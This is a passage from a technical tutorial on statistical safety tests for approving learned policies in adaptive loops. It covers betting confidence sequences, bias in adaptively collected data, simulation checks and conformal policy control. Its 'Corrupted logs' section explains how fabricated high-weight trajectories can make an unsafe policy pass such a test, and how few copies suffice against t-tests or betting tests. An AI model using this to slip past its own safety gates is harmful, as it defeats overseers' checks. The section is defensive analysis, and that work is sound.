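Karampatziakis and colleagues assume independent observations from one fixed behavior policy. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that the behavior policy may change after every episode, provided it is predictable. The proof barely changes, because the wealth argument depends only on the conditional mean of the weighted return. They also allow doubly robust terms, but limit the bets more tightly because those terms can be negative.

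In the running example, this lets the operator carry wealth across the approval. Suppose the operator named the candidate before batch one and bets 0.045 while the first policy runs. After 1,000 episodes, the wealth is typically about 8. If the second policy then takes over and the operator raises the bet to 0.42, the wealth reaches 20 after about 40 more episodes. If the first policy continues instead, reaching 20 takes about 420 more. The new bet is still predictable, so the guarantee holds.

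The same paper covers differences between any two policies, neither of which has to be running. For policies with weights $W^{(1)}_t$ and $W^{(2)}_t$, the term

$$W^{(1)}_tR_t - \big[1 - W^{(2)}_t(1-R_t)\big]$$

has the difference in values as its mean and is never below −1. A single bet on it avoids splitting delta between two separate bounds. An operator can use this to compare a candidate with the initial policy long after that policy has stopped running.

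A change in the candidate's value is harder to handle. If the value in episode $t$ is $v_t$, the natural target is the average so far, $\bar v_t = (v_1 + \dots + v_t)/t$. The betting wealth is a product whose $i$th factor depends on $v_i$, so the average alone does not determine it. Episodes with larger bets also count more. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the betting confidence sequence stopped containing the average after the candidate's value changed abruptly at episode 1,000.

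Their remedy replaces the product with the exponential form from the previous section and keeps $\lambda$ the same in every episode. For a weighted return $Y_t$ and a prediction $\hat Y_t$ made beforehand, the process

$$\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^t (Y_i - v_i) - \psi(\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^t(Y_i - \hat Y_i)^2\Big)$$

contains the values only through their sum, which is $t\bar v_t$. It is a supermartingale however the values move, and it gives a lower bound on their average. A single $\lambda$ works best at one amount of data, so the paper averages the process over many values of $\lambda$, as in the method of mixtures. The result holds for all times at once, but the operator can no longer keep the highest lower bound seen so far, because the average it applied to may since have fallen.

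This bound covers past performance, which may differ from what the candidate would achieve if deployed now. Suppose the second policy is running and, after 1,000 episodes, outside conditions lower both success chances by 0.22, so the candidate's value falls from 0.82 to 0.60. After another 300 episodes, its average value over all 1,300 is still 0.77. With $\lambda = 0.14$, the lower bound is about 0.735, and the test approves a candidate that is now far below the threshold. Using only recent episodes would reduce the problem but widen the bound, and an operator who tries several windows has to divide delta among them.

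Gated deployment handles this kind of change better. The drop affects both actions equally, so the difference between the candidate and the second policy stays at 0.02, and the betting test of that difference remains valid. But the test shows only that the candidate is better than the policy now running, which may have fallen below the threshold.

The same construction can also monitor a system after approval, with the hypothesis reversed. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks a learned function of a robot's state whose expected value should never rise while the system is safe. The wealth grows when the function rises, and an alarm goes off when the wealth reaches $1/\delta$. If the safety condition still holds, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta$ in each episode. With $\delta = 0.05$, that is up to five false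 alarms per hundred episodes on average. An alarm is evidence that the safety argument no longer fits the system, but it does not mean that an accident is about to happen.

### Evidence about several policies

Each new candidate in the loop starts with a wealth of 1, which can seem wasteful. A test of one candidate can validly pool data from several behavior policies, as in the bet that continued from batch one to batch two, but pooling the evidence about several candidates tests a different hypothesis.

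Suppose an operator tests three candidates one after another on separate episodes, and the wealth in each test grows from 1 to 3. If all three candidates are unsafe, the product of the three wealths is still a supermartingale, so it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The product is 27, so the operator can reject the hypothesis that all three are unsafe. But this doesn't show which candidate is safe. None has reached 20 on its own, and the most recent candidate, the one the operator wants to deploy, could be the worst.

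Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, discuss this distinction for a neural network that changes during training. They train a network to choose measurements, decide when to stop and report an answer that should be correct with a set probability. Training does not guarantee this probability, so the finished network needs a separate test. A martingale pooled over checkpoints, the saved versions of the network, can reject the hypothesis that all checkpoints are bad. It certifies a particular checkpoint only under a persistence assumption, for example that once one checkpoint is good, all later ones are too. Without that assumption, each checkpoint needs its own martingale and its own share of delta.

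Persistence is a strong assumption in an approval loop because each candidate comes from a new search, which may overfit, and a later policy can be worse than an earlier one. Testing each policy separately is safer. *StreamLTT* does this for its fixed list of policies, giving each an equal share of delta.

Delta cannot be divided equally among an unlimited number of tests. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) solves this problem for robots and other systems that learn in a simulator. Its method, Dejavu, trains each candidate in simulation, freezes it, and tests it with a betting confidence sequence on real data from the current policy. Like Daedalus, Dejavu keeps the test data after a refusal and discards them after an approval.

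The total error probability over all tests is at most $\delta$, apart from the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test runs at level 0.0125, so the wealth has to reach 80 instead of 20. In the running example, this raises the average wait from about 140 to about 200 episodes. When a candidate is approved, the level of its test carries over to the next test, as in the procedure of Feng and colleagues. If every candidate passes, the second test runs at 0.018, the third at 0.021, and the level approaches 0.032. If the first candidate fails, the second test runs at only 0.00625.

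Tangri and Calliess allow data to be reused after a refusal only if neither the real data collected under the current policy nor the results of tests on them influence how a candidate is trained or chosen. A simulator makes this practical because candidates can be trained and chosen without the real data. An inaccurate simulator makes good candidates rarer but does not make the test less safe. An engineer who adjusts the simulator after seeing why a candidate failed would violate the condition.

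Their test also bounds a weighted cost from above, but it clips the weights, which can make the bound too low. The guarantee therefore assumes that the weights never exceed the cap. An operator can check this assumption from the data, because the average clipped weight falls below 1 if it fails. For whole-trajectory weights and costs scaled between 0 and 1, a bet on the weight multiplied by (1 − cost) would not need a cap.

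In three simulated control tasks with 20 runs each, Dejavu stayed within its allowed error rate of 10% and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The 2015 procedure of Thomas and colleagues was also safe but barely improved on the initial policy. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of betting, because the older procedure had to find candidate policies using a fifth of the real data, while Dejavu could use a simulator. Twenty runs are also too few to measure an error rate of this size precisely.

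### A language model that changes while in use

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies betting tests to specialist language models that keep learning after deployment. Its example is a hospital that runs its own model for clinical questions and updates it weekly on local cases. An automatic verifier checks each answer against rules on dosage, contraindications and guideline citations. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail this check.

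The system gives each answer a score, with lower scores for more confident answers, and releases the answer if the score is at or below a cutoff. A higher cutoff releases more answers but usually lets through more failures. The method keeps a separate wealth for each of 15 possible cutoffs and bets against the hypothesis that at least 5% of answers scoring at or below that cutoff fail. With a bet of 0.5, each answer scoring at or below the cutoff multiplies the wealth by 1.025 if it passes the check and by 0.525 if it fails, so one failure cancels the gain from about 26 passes. The method uses the highest cutoff whose wealth has reached its target. If no cutoff qualifies, it releases nothing.

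Each cutoff gets its own share of delta. For a delta of 0.05, the wealth target in the first period is about 490. With a bet of 0.5, a cutoff reaches that target after about 250 answers if none of them fails. A strict limit on failures therefore requires a long trial even for an excellent model.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The model and the scoring rule for each round are fixed before that round, so updates happen only between rounds.
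- The failure rate does not fall as the cutoff rises. The operator calibrates the score on separate data to achieve this.
- The verifier is deterministic, and the guarantee covers only the errors it can detect.
- The set of safe cutoffs stays stable within each period, apart from a limited drift that widens the bound.

The last assumption matters because a cutoff's wealth depends on past answers. If an update makes the model worse, a cutoff that accumulated enough wealth before the update can remain in use after it is no longer safe. One version of the method limits this problem by restarting the tests at set times. The guarantee also allows the share of failures among released answers to exceed the limit. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the excess stays below a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of releases.

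In 480 replayed streams from eight benchmarks, the method's share of failures never exceeded the limit. At the settings used for the main comparison, the method released about 53% of answers on average, while five other online methods exceeded the limit in every stream. However, the limits were often much looser than the hospital's 5%, and all four medical benchmarks used 20%.

In a further test, the researchers updated the models between rounds in five settings. The limit held in all 100 streams, while the method released at least half of the answers. These streams are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the researchers created them by shuffling and repeating 10,300 real rounds, and shuffling breaks up the order in which the model changed.

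The researchers also arranged answers in 16 deliberately difficult orders, for 160 streams in total. The limit held in all of them, but the method released no answers in 9 of the 16 orders. Releasing no answers satisfies the contract, but it would be of no use to a hospital.

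## Where methods built for independent data fail, and how to detect it

Many methods for independent data still work within a single batch. If one policy runs for a preset number of episodes in an unchanging environment, and the operator fixed the candidate beforehand, the episodes are independent given the history. The t-test, the bootstrap and empirical Bernstein bounds are then as reliable as on any other independent dataset of that size. They can fail when the operator pools several batches or uses the results to decide how much data to collect. Azuma's form of Hoeffding's bound remains valid when batches are pooled.

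| Method | Within one batch | Across batches of an approval loop |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's bound | Valid | Valid if the history fixes each range and the operator sets a limit on the summed squares in advance |
| Empirical Bernstein bound for independent data | Valid | Needs a martingale version |
| Average return of one action | Unbiased | Too high or too low, depending on how the loop reacts |
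| t-test and bootstrap | Approximate | Unreliable unless the total variance settles |
| Returns model fitted by cross-fitting | Valid | Invalid; the model may use only past episodes |
| Balance heuristic | Same as plain weights | Cross-time bias |
| Single steps treated as independent samples | Invalid | Invalid |

### Averages when results decide the amount of data

Suppose an action succeeds with probability 1/2 and each operator tries it at most twice. One operator stops after a success, and another continues only after a success. The four possible pairs of outcomes are equally likely.

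| First episode | Second episode, if it happens | Average when stopping after a success | Average when continuing only after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 1 | 1 |
| Success | Failure | 1 | 1/2 |
| Failure | Success | 1/2 | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Neither mean equals 0.5, although every episode has a 50% chance of success. Both operators still expect the correct number of successes, 0.75 in an average of 1.5 episodes. The error comes from dividing by the number of episodes, which depends on the results. When an operator stops after a success, a first episode that succeeds makes up the whole average, while one that fails makes up only half.

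Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for this bias. If $\hat\mu$ is the average return of an action and $N$ is the number of times the policies took it, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

For the operator who stops after a success, the covariance is −0.1875 and the expected count is 1.5, so the bias is +0.125.

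The covariance is usually positive in learning systems, because they take an action more often when it has done well. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that every action's average return, measured at a time fixed in advance, is then biased downward or at best unbiased. As in the trial of Hadad and colleagues, this happens because later data correct a lucky start more often than an unlucky one.

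Nie and colleagues work out a case with three episodes, in which the system tries each of two actions once and then repeats the one that did better. With the success chances of the running example, and ties going to "new", the average for "new", which has the higher success chance, is 0.032 too low, and the average for "usual" is 0.011 too low.

Shin and colleagues call the title of that paper misleading for practitioners, because the result covers only a fixed action at a fixed time. Stopping when an action looks good pushes its average up, and so does reporting whichever action looks best. When a system does all these things, the net bias can be positive or negative. Shin and colleagues prove that, for one widely used algorithm that searches for the best action, the average of the action it finally reports is always biased upward.

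An approval loop has all three effects: moving to policies that favor successful actions lowers the averages, collecting more data until a candidate passes raises them, and choosing the candidate by its results adds target bias. The first effect is small in the running example. By the earlier normal approximation, the average for "new" over both batches is about 0.001 too low, while its standard error is at least 0.012. The effect is larger when an action has few episodes, or when how often it is chosen next depends strongly on its average so far.

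An average that is too low can still be unsafe. If the operator uses the current policy's average return as the threshold, an underestimate makes the test easier to pass. A team that investigates failures can also make the average too high instead, because it collects more data on an action after bad results.

### The t-test and the bootstrap on lopsided data

The t-test replaces a guaranteed margin with about 1.65 standard errors, on the assumption that the average is approximately normally distributed. The bootstrap draws many new datasets from the logged one, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages. Thomas and colleagues call a procedure that uses either test "semi-safe", meaning it would be safe if a false but reasonable assumption were true. They argue that in a changing environment the error from assuming normality may be minor compared with the error from assuming that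 nothing changes, but the two errors can add up.

Even within one batch, the reliability of the t-test depends on which tail of the data is long. Plain weighted returns have a long upper tail. A single huge return $x$ among $n$ episodes raises the average by $x/n$ and the standard error by nearly the same amount, so the lower bound falls. This explains why, in the skewed-data simulation of Thomas and colleagues, the t-test's error rate was below the allowed 5% in small samples and approached it as the samples grew.

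Doubly robust terms can have a long lower tail, which can make the t-test fail badly. Suppose the behavior policy takes "new" with probability 0.001 and the candidate takes it with probability 0.5. "New" always fails and "usual" always succeeds, so the candidate's value is 0.5. With a constant prediction of 1, each term is $1 - W_t(1-R_t)$, which equals 1 after "usual" and −499 after "new".

In 37% of batches of 1,000 episodes, "new" never occurs. Every term is then 1, the sample variance is zero, and the t-test gives a lower bound of 1. The bootstrap gives the same bound because every resampled dataset also consists of ones. Freedman's inequality avoids this problem because it uses the mean squared weight, which the operator computes from the policies. Its margin here is 1.2, so no candidate could pass.

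### Variance that never settles

For dependent data, a normal approximation needs a martingale version of the central limit theorem. The usual version requires stability, meaning that the summed conditional variance approaches the same amount in every run as the data grow. For the average return of one action, the number of times the policies take that action must therefore approach a number that could be predicted before the experiment starts.

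Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, prove that several common learning algorithms violate this condition when two actions are equally good. Thompson sampling, for example, takes each action with the probability that it is the better one. After a first batch that used both actions equally, this probability for action 1 is about $\Phi(Z)$ in large samples, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $Z$ is the observed difference divided by its standard error. If the actions are equally good, $Z$ has a standard normal distribution however large the batch is, because more data shrink the difference and its standard error at the same rate. The probability of taking action 1 in the next batch is therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from any limits the operator sets, and doesn't settle on a fixed value as the first batch grows.

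If one action is better, the probability eventually settles. But for any batch size, there is a difference between the actions small enough that the normal approximation is still poor. The same problem arises in an approval loop near the threshold. If a policy's value equals the threshold, a test with an exact 5% error rate passes it in 5% of runs, whether the batch has a thousand episodes or a million, so the choice of policy to collect the next batch stays random.

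An example with two equal batches shows how this can affect a bound. Two actions are equally good, and the first policy takes each half the time. In the second batch, the action that did better in the first gets 95% of the episodes. To estimate the value of a policy that takes each action half the time, an analyst averages the two observed success rates and computes a standard error from the actual counts.

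In large samples, the estimate is on average 0.28 standard errors too low. Larger batches do not help, because the bias shrinks no faster than the standard error. A 95% lower bound is too high in only 2.2% of runs, but a 95% upper bound is too low in 7.8%. These rates add up to exactly 10%, the correct error rate for a two-sided 90% interval, so an analyst who checked only two-sided coverage would find nothing wrong. If the second batch gave 95% of its episodes to the action that did worse, the two rates would swap, and a safety test at level 0.05 would err in 7.8% of runs.

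### What the experiments found

*Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models* (Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues, 2017) simulates a trial of two identical treatments with 1,000 patients. Three common learning algorithms assigned the treatments, and the trial was repeated 5,000 times for each. The target was the average of the two mean outcomes, as in the two-batch case above. In a related simulation, the share of patients on the first treatment varied widely between runs. One algorithm gave 90% of patients the treatment that looked better so far and the rest a random one, and in most of its runs it assigned one treatment far more often than the other.

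Normal intervals did not achieve their nominal coverage. Intervals from the 2011 self-normalized bound covered the true value in nearly 100% of runs, whatever confidence level the researchers chose, so they were valid but wider than necessary.

Deshpande and colleagues propose adding a weighted sum of the prediction errors to the usual estimate, which reduces bias but increases variance. Each weight depends only on the past, so the added noise forms a martingale. The method does not need the action probabilities, and it works when the past fully determines the policy's choices, where importance weights fail. Its intervals often had the intended coverage. They were wider than intervals based on a normal approximation, but at moderate confidence levels they were narrower than those from the self-normalized bound for all three algorithms.

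Zhang and colleagues simulated two equally good actions and tested at the 5% level whether they differed. They used batches of 25 episodes, kept every action probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and ran 100,000 simulations. Pooled averages produced false positives more than 5% of the time. So did the adaptively weighted method of Hadad and colleagues in small samples, but its error rate was correct from about 500 episodes on. That is consistent with the simulations Hadad and colleagues ran, which were mostly larger and showed roughly correct coverage. The self-normalized bound controlled this error rate but rarely detected a real difference.

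Zhang and colleagues address the problem by analyzing each batch separately. Within a batch the action probabilities are fixed, so the difference between the two actions, divided by that batch's standard error, is approximately standard normal whatever happened in earlier batches. These standardized differences are therefore approximately independent, and their sum divided by the square root of the number of batches is also approximately standard normal. The method was more reliable than adaptive weighting below about 300 episodes and slightly less able to detect real differences in larger samples. It also tolerates changes between batches that affect both actions equally.

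An operator can use the same construction in a safety test. For each batch, the operator subtracts the threshold from the average weighted return and divides the difference by that batch's standard error. The operator then adds the results, divides the sum by the square root of the number of batches, and approves the candidate if the final value is at least 1.65. The operator has to fix the number of batches in advance, because stopping at the first pass would again raise the error rate.

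| Margin for the candidate, plain weights | If the second policy runs | If the first continues |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-by-batch normal test | 0.026 | 0.060 |
| Plug-in martingale bound, new variance estimate after approval | 0.040 | 0.091 |

The normal test's margin is about a third narrower, but its 5% error rate is only approximate, and each batch must be large enough for the approximation to hold.

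### When normal approximations are restored

The other remedies also aim to make the variance predictable, by choosing suitable weights or by restricting how the policies change. Like the correction of Deshpande and colleagues, *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) adds weighted prediction errors to a least-squares estimate. It gives conditions under which the result is normal in large samples. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) derives confidence intervals for the average treatment effect, based on a normal approximation, that reach the smallest possible large-sample variance under weaker assumptions than earlier work needed. It also provides confidence sequences, whose guarantee holds at every sample size.

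*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026), the most recent of these results, comes closest to an approval loop. It estimates how much a policy learned during an experiment improves on a baseline. To avoid target bias, it repeatedly trains a policy on the data so far and evaluates it on later episodes. The intervals are valid in large samples, but the argument relies on added stability. Without that stability, the interval would still cover a weighted average of the successive learned policies' values, but this average might not approach the intended target fast enough.

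A weighted average over several learned policies is not enough for a safety test, because the operator wants to deploy the latest policy, which could be worse than the average.

### Steps inside an episode

An episode with ten decisions gives ten rewards, and it is tempting to count 1,000 such episodes as 10,000 samples. But rewards from the same episode usually resemble each other: a patient who responds well in the first week is likely to do well in the second. If any two rewards in an episode have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average over $T$ steps per episode is

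$$1 + (T-1)\rho$$

times what it would be for independent rewards. With ten steps and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9. A nominal 5% test that ignores the correlation then errs in about 12% of runs. If all ten rewards in an episode are identical, it errs in about 30%.

Treating rewards from the same episode as independent fails even without an approval loop, when one policy collected all the data. Martingale bounds do not fix this, because a reward's deviation from the overall mean does not average zero given the earlier steps of the episode. The simplest solution is to summarize each episode with one number, such as its weighted return.

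Single steps can be used legitimately only if the situation records everything that matters for the future, so that the next situation is a fresh random draw given the current situation and action. Madhow and colleagues rely on this property in their tapes to estimate how the environment behaves, and they compute a policy's value from those estimates. Even then, some of the theory for independent episodes does not carry over, because it treats the errors from successive steps as a martingale. Madhow and colleagues note that this structure disappears when earlier episodes influence later policies. Their worst-case bounds are looser by a factor of the square root of the episode length.

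### Simulating the whole loop

The operator can rarely tell from real data whether a safety test errs too often, because they don't know the policies' true values, but they can check this in a simulation.

1. Build a simulated environment in which the value of every policy is known, and set it up so that the candidates fall just below the threshold.
2. Run the complete loop in it with the code used in practice, including the search for candidates, the tests, the approvals and the rules for collecting more data.
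3. Record every approval of a policy whose value is below the threshold.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, and compare the share of false approvals with delta.

In the running example, lowering the success chance of "new" from 0.9 to 0.73 gives the second policy a value of 0.715 and the candidate a value of 0.718, so every approval at a threshold of 0.72 is false. The operator would learn little from candidates far below the threshold, because even a faulty test would reject most of them. Simulating a single test on fresh data would leave out the dependence that the loop creates.

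If the true rate is 5%, the standard error of the observed rate over 1,000 runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7 percentage points. The operator should therefore expect between about 36 and 64 false approvals. That is precise enough to catch the operator who tests after 1,000 and again after 2,000 episodes, whose error rate is about 8%. Detecting a true rate of 6% with a probability of 80% takes about 3,100 runs. If 1,000 runs produce no false approval at all, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but as with Daedalus2, it is worth repeating the simulation with a less conservative test.

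The operator should count errors separately for the first test, the second and so on, because leaks from reused data can grow with each test and an average over all tests would hide this. The operator should also simulate more than one environment because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the correct cutoff for a test can depend on quantities the analyst doesn't know, such as the expected rewards and the noise. The simulations should include actions that are equally good or nearly so, because action probabilities fail to settle in those cases.

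If the error rate is too high, the "shadow" data of Madhow and colleagues can help find the cause. The operator reruns each simulated loop's policies for the same numbers of episodes and applies the test to the new data, which did not influence the policies or the choice of candidate. If the test errs too often only on the original data, the cause is the dependence, for example through target bias or result-dependent counts. If it errs as often on both, the bound itself is the likely problem, as with a t-test on data with a long lower tail.

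### Corrupted logs

A simulation contains only the faults that its designer thought of. If the simulator assumes that the environment does not react to past actions, a perfect error rate provides no evidence that this is true. It also generates clean records, while real ones pass through sensors, forms and conversion programs. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, mention research on sepsis treatment that used handwritten doctors' notes. ("Seldonian" refers to algorithms that limit the probability of returning an unsafe policy.)

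They study the worst case, in which an attacker adds $k$ fabricated trajectories to $n$ real ones so that a bad candidate passes. The best attack is to repeat a trajectory with the largest possible weight $w$ and a return of 1. For plain weighted returns and Hoeffding's bound, this raises the lower bound by at most

$$w\left(\frac{k}{n+k} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}\right).$$

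The first term is the effect on the average, and the other two come from the slightly smaller margin. For the 1,000 episodes of batch one, a single fabricated episode can raise the lower bound by at most 0.006. In batch two, where the largest weight is 1.2, the limit is 0.001. But with ten decisions per episode, weights under the first policy can reach 60 million, and a single fabricated episode can raise the bound by up to about 62,000.

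The experiments used 1,500 real trajectories from a small grid world and from a simulator of diabetes treatment. The candidate was worse than the behavior policy in both, with 0.73 against 0.80 in the grid world and 0.15 against 0.22 in the diabetes simulation. With weighted importance sampling, one fabricated trajectory was enough to make the worse candidate pass. That estimate divides by the sum of the weights, so one very large weight dominates the others and pushes the estimate close to 1.

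With plain weighted returns, it took 49 fabricated trajectories, about 3% of the data, to make the candidate pass in both domains. The number is the same in both because the largest weight multiplies both the effect of the attack and Hoeffding's margin. When that weight is huge, a candidate passes once $k/(n+k)$ exceeds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2(n+k))}$, where $k$ is the number of fabricated trajectories and $n$ the number of real ones. For $\delta = 0.05$, this first happens at $k = 49$. The apparent robustness comes from a margin so wide that good candidates would almost never pass either.

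Tighter tests can be easier to fool. In a t-test on plain weighted returns, $k$ copies of a huge return $x$ among $n$ returns raise the average by $kx/n$ and bring the standard error to about $\sqrt{k}\,x/n$. The lower bound becomes large and positive when $\sqrt{k}$ exceeds 1.65, so three copies are enough for a dataset of any size, while one copy can be enough in a betting test.

Ozisik and Thomas's method, Panacea, caps the weights. The user sets upper limits on the number of corrupted trajectories and the acceptable error, and the method computes the cap from them. With a strict setting, weighted importance sampling in the diabetes simulation withstood 64 fabricated trajectories instead of none. The protection depends on the user's limit on corrupted trajectories, which may be hard to know. A lower cap also makes good candidates fail more often.

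Fabricated trajectories are hard to recognize because genuine trajectories with large weights are also unusual. With plain weighted returns, a simple precaution is to set the few largest to zero and recompute the bound. If the decision changes, it depends on those few records, and someone should check them against their original source before approving the candidate.

After an approval, the new policy's own returns provide a check that does not need importance weights or logged probabilities. In the earlier example of a faulty log, the weighted returns gave an estimate of 0.92 for a candidate whose value was 0.82. After 1,000 episodes, the candidate's plain average return would be about eight standard errors below that estimate. A small drop is normal because approval favors candidates whose estimates are high by chance. In the running example, the second policy's value is 0.80, but its estimate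 averages 0.83 in the runs where it passes. The operator should therefore compare the new returns with the threshold rather than with the estimate. This check cannot prevent the deployment of a bad policy, but it can limit how long that policy runs.

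## Reweighting permutations of the history as an alternative to martingale bounds

Martingale bounds handle dependence by following the data in time order, which works because each error averages zero given everything before it. Methods based on conformal prediction instead treat the logged episodes and the next one as an unordered collection and compute how likely each episode was to come last.

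Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one. Its standard form assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the data is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. Given 99 past errors, the next error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is no larger than the 95th smallest past error with probability at least 0.95.

Conformal risk control applies the same idea to average losses. Here the loss is 1 minus the return, so a policy's risk, which is its expected loss, is 1 minus its value. If 20 of 99 past episodes failed, the method counts the unknown next episode as a failure and estimates the risk as 21/100.

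### How likely each order was

In an approval loop, some orderings of the data are more likely than others, because each policy depends on earlier data and determines what data come next. This dependence is called feedback covariate shift. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept to 2022 work on biomolecular design.

Number the logged episodes from 1 to $n$ and call the next one $n+1$. Let $F_i$ be the total probability of all the orders in which episode $i$ comes last. The permutation weight of episode $i$ is the probability that it came last, given the unordered collection:

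$$p_i = \frac{F_i}{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_{n+1}}.$$

If situations and outcomes follow the same distributions in every episode, their probabilities cancel, and only the probabilities of the actions remain.

Suppose the first policy of the running example took "new" in one logged episode, and the candidate then takes "usual". This order has probability $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$, and the reverse order has probability $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. The "new" episode therefore gets a weight of $0.54/0.58 = 0.93$. Dividing the ordinary importance weights by their sum gives the same result, $6/(6 + 0.44) = 0.93$. The two methods agree whenever a single fixed policy collected all the logged data.

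They differ once a policy reacts to the data. In the earlier two-episode example for the balance heuristic, the first policy and the candidate each pick action 1 with probability 0.5. The second policy picks it with probability 0.1 if the first episode's action was 1, and 0.5 if it was 2. Suppose the first logged action was 1, and the two logged actions and the candidate's next action together consist of two 1s and one 2.

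| Order of actions | Probability if the second policy reacts to the reordered data | Probability if the second policy stays as it actually ran |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Chance that action 1 came last | 0.350 / 0.375 = 0.93 | 0.250 / 0.275 = 0.91 |

The middle column shows the exact calculation, which gives the correct value, 0.5, when averaged over everything that could happen in the three episodes. Holding the policies fixed while permuting the data gives an average of 0.526, which is closer than the balance heuristic's 0.583 but still too high.

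Computing the weights exactly is rarely practical. Twenty logged episodes plus the next one can be ordered in about $5 \times 10^{19}$ ways, and an exact calculation would have to rerun the learning algorithm for each ordering.

### A dial between a safe policy and an optimized one

Conformal Policy Control does not test whether a candidate is safe. It starts with a policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is known to be acceptable and an optimized policy $\pi$ of unknown risk, and mixes them:

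$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto \min\{\pi(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\}.$$

The number $\beta$ works like a dial. A small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the optimized policy.

We can illustrate the dial by changing the running example so that "new" succeeds only half the time and the operator accepts a failure rate of up to 0.36. The first policy is the safe one, and the optimized policy takes "new" with probability 0.6.

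| $\beta$ | Chance of "new" | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 1.7 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The operator can run any of these mixtures without computing its probabilities in full. At $\beta = 1.7$, the system draws an action from the safe policy, always accepts "new", accepts "usual" 26% of the time, and draws again after a rejection. This matters for language models, which have too many possible outputs to list.

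The operator doesn't know the failure rates, so the method estimates them. It raises $\beta$ step by step from the safe end. At each step, it computes the weighted average loss, including an imaginary next episode with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. It stops at the last value before this average exceeds the limit. Choosing the best-looking setting creates a selection effect much like target bias, and the guarantee has to account for it.

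For losses between 0 and 1 and a limit $\alpha$, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next deployment is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\ 1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one observation replaces another. With 1,000 episodes in the example, $\varepsilon$ is roughly 1% to 2%, so the guaranteed limit is about 0.37 instead of 0.36. Some term of this kind is necessary. For a related procedure in which the dial changes the loss instead of the policy, the paper constructs a case with three observations where the expected loss is 1.5 times the limit.

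A limit on expected loss is much weaker than a safety test's guarantee. In the example, the imaginary failure raises the estimate by about 0.002, while the estimate's standard error is 0.019. By a normal approximation, the chosen policy's true failure rate is above 0.36 in about 46% of runs. The limit on expected loss still holds because runs with a lower failure rate balance these out.

The guarantee also requires exact permutation weights. In practice, the method weights each episode by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under a mixture of all past policies, and then divides by the sum of the weights. This is the normalized balance heuristic, so the weight on an old episode again depends on later policies.

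The experiments therefore test the approximation as well as the theory. Prinster and colleagues first simulated learners that choose which records to label next, using datasets on robot arm movement, airfoil noise and healthcare use. The method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the target of 0.2 while the learner's prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without the constraint.

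In a harder task that imitated the design of biological molecules, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Control kept it near the chosen limit, and limits above 0.6 slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations. In a two-dimensional search problem with a limit of 0.4, a standard method exceeded the limit at all three settings tried. The controlled version stayed below it and found solutions about as good or better.

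These results are evidence about average violation rates, which is what the theorem covers. They do not show how often an individual deployed policy exceeded its limit.

### From expected risk to high probability

In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for the stronger guarantee that the next deployed policy exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$. To approximate the weights, they build a table with one row per policy and one column per episode. Each entry is the probability that the policy gives to the action in that episode. Sinkhorn iterations rescale the rows and columns in turn until every row and column sums to 1. The candidate's row then contains the approximate weights.

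The approximation can be poor with very few episodes. In the example with one logged "new" and a next "usual", it gives "new" a weight of 0.79 instead of 0.93. It improves quickly with more data. Guo and colleagues computed the exact weights for 70 and 80 observations from a breast cancer dataset, with the policies held fixed. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the Sinkhorn and exact weights was about 0.001. For 70 observations, the estimated rate of missed cancers was 0.026 with Sinkhorn weights and 0.024 with exact ones. The difference between the weights was similar, at 0.0013, in a comparison that retrained the policies for each order over five rounds of ten observations.

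The safety margin comes from a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap:

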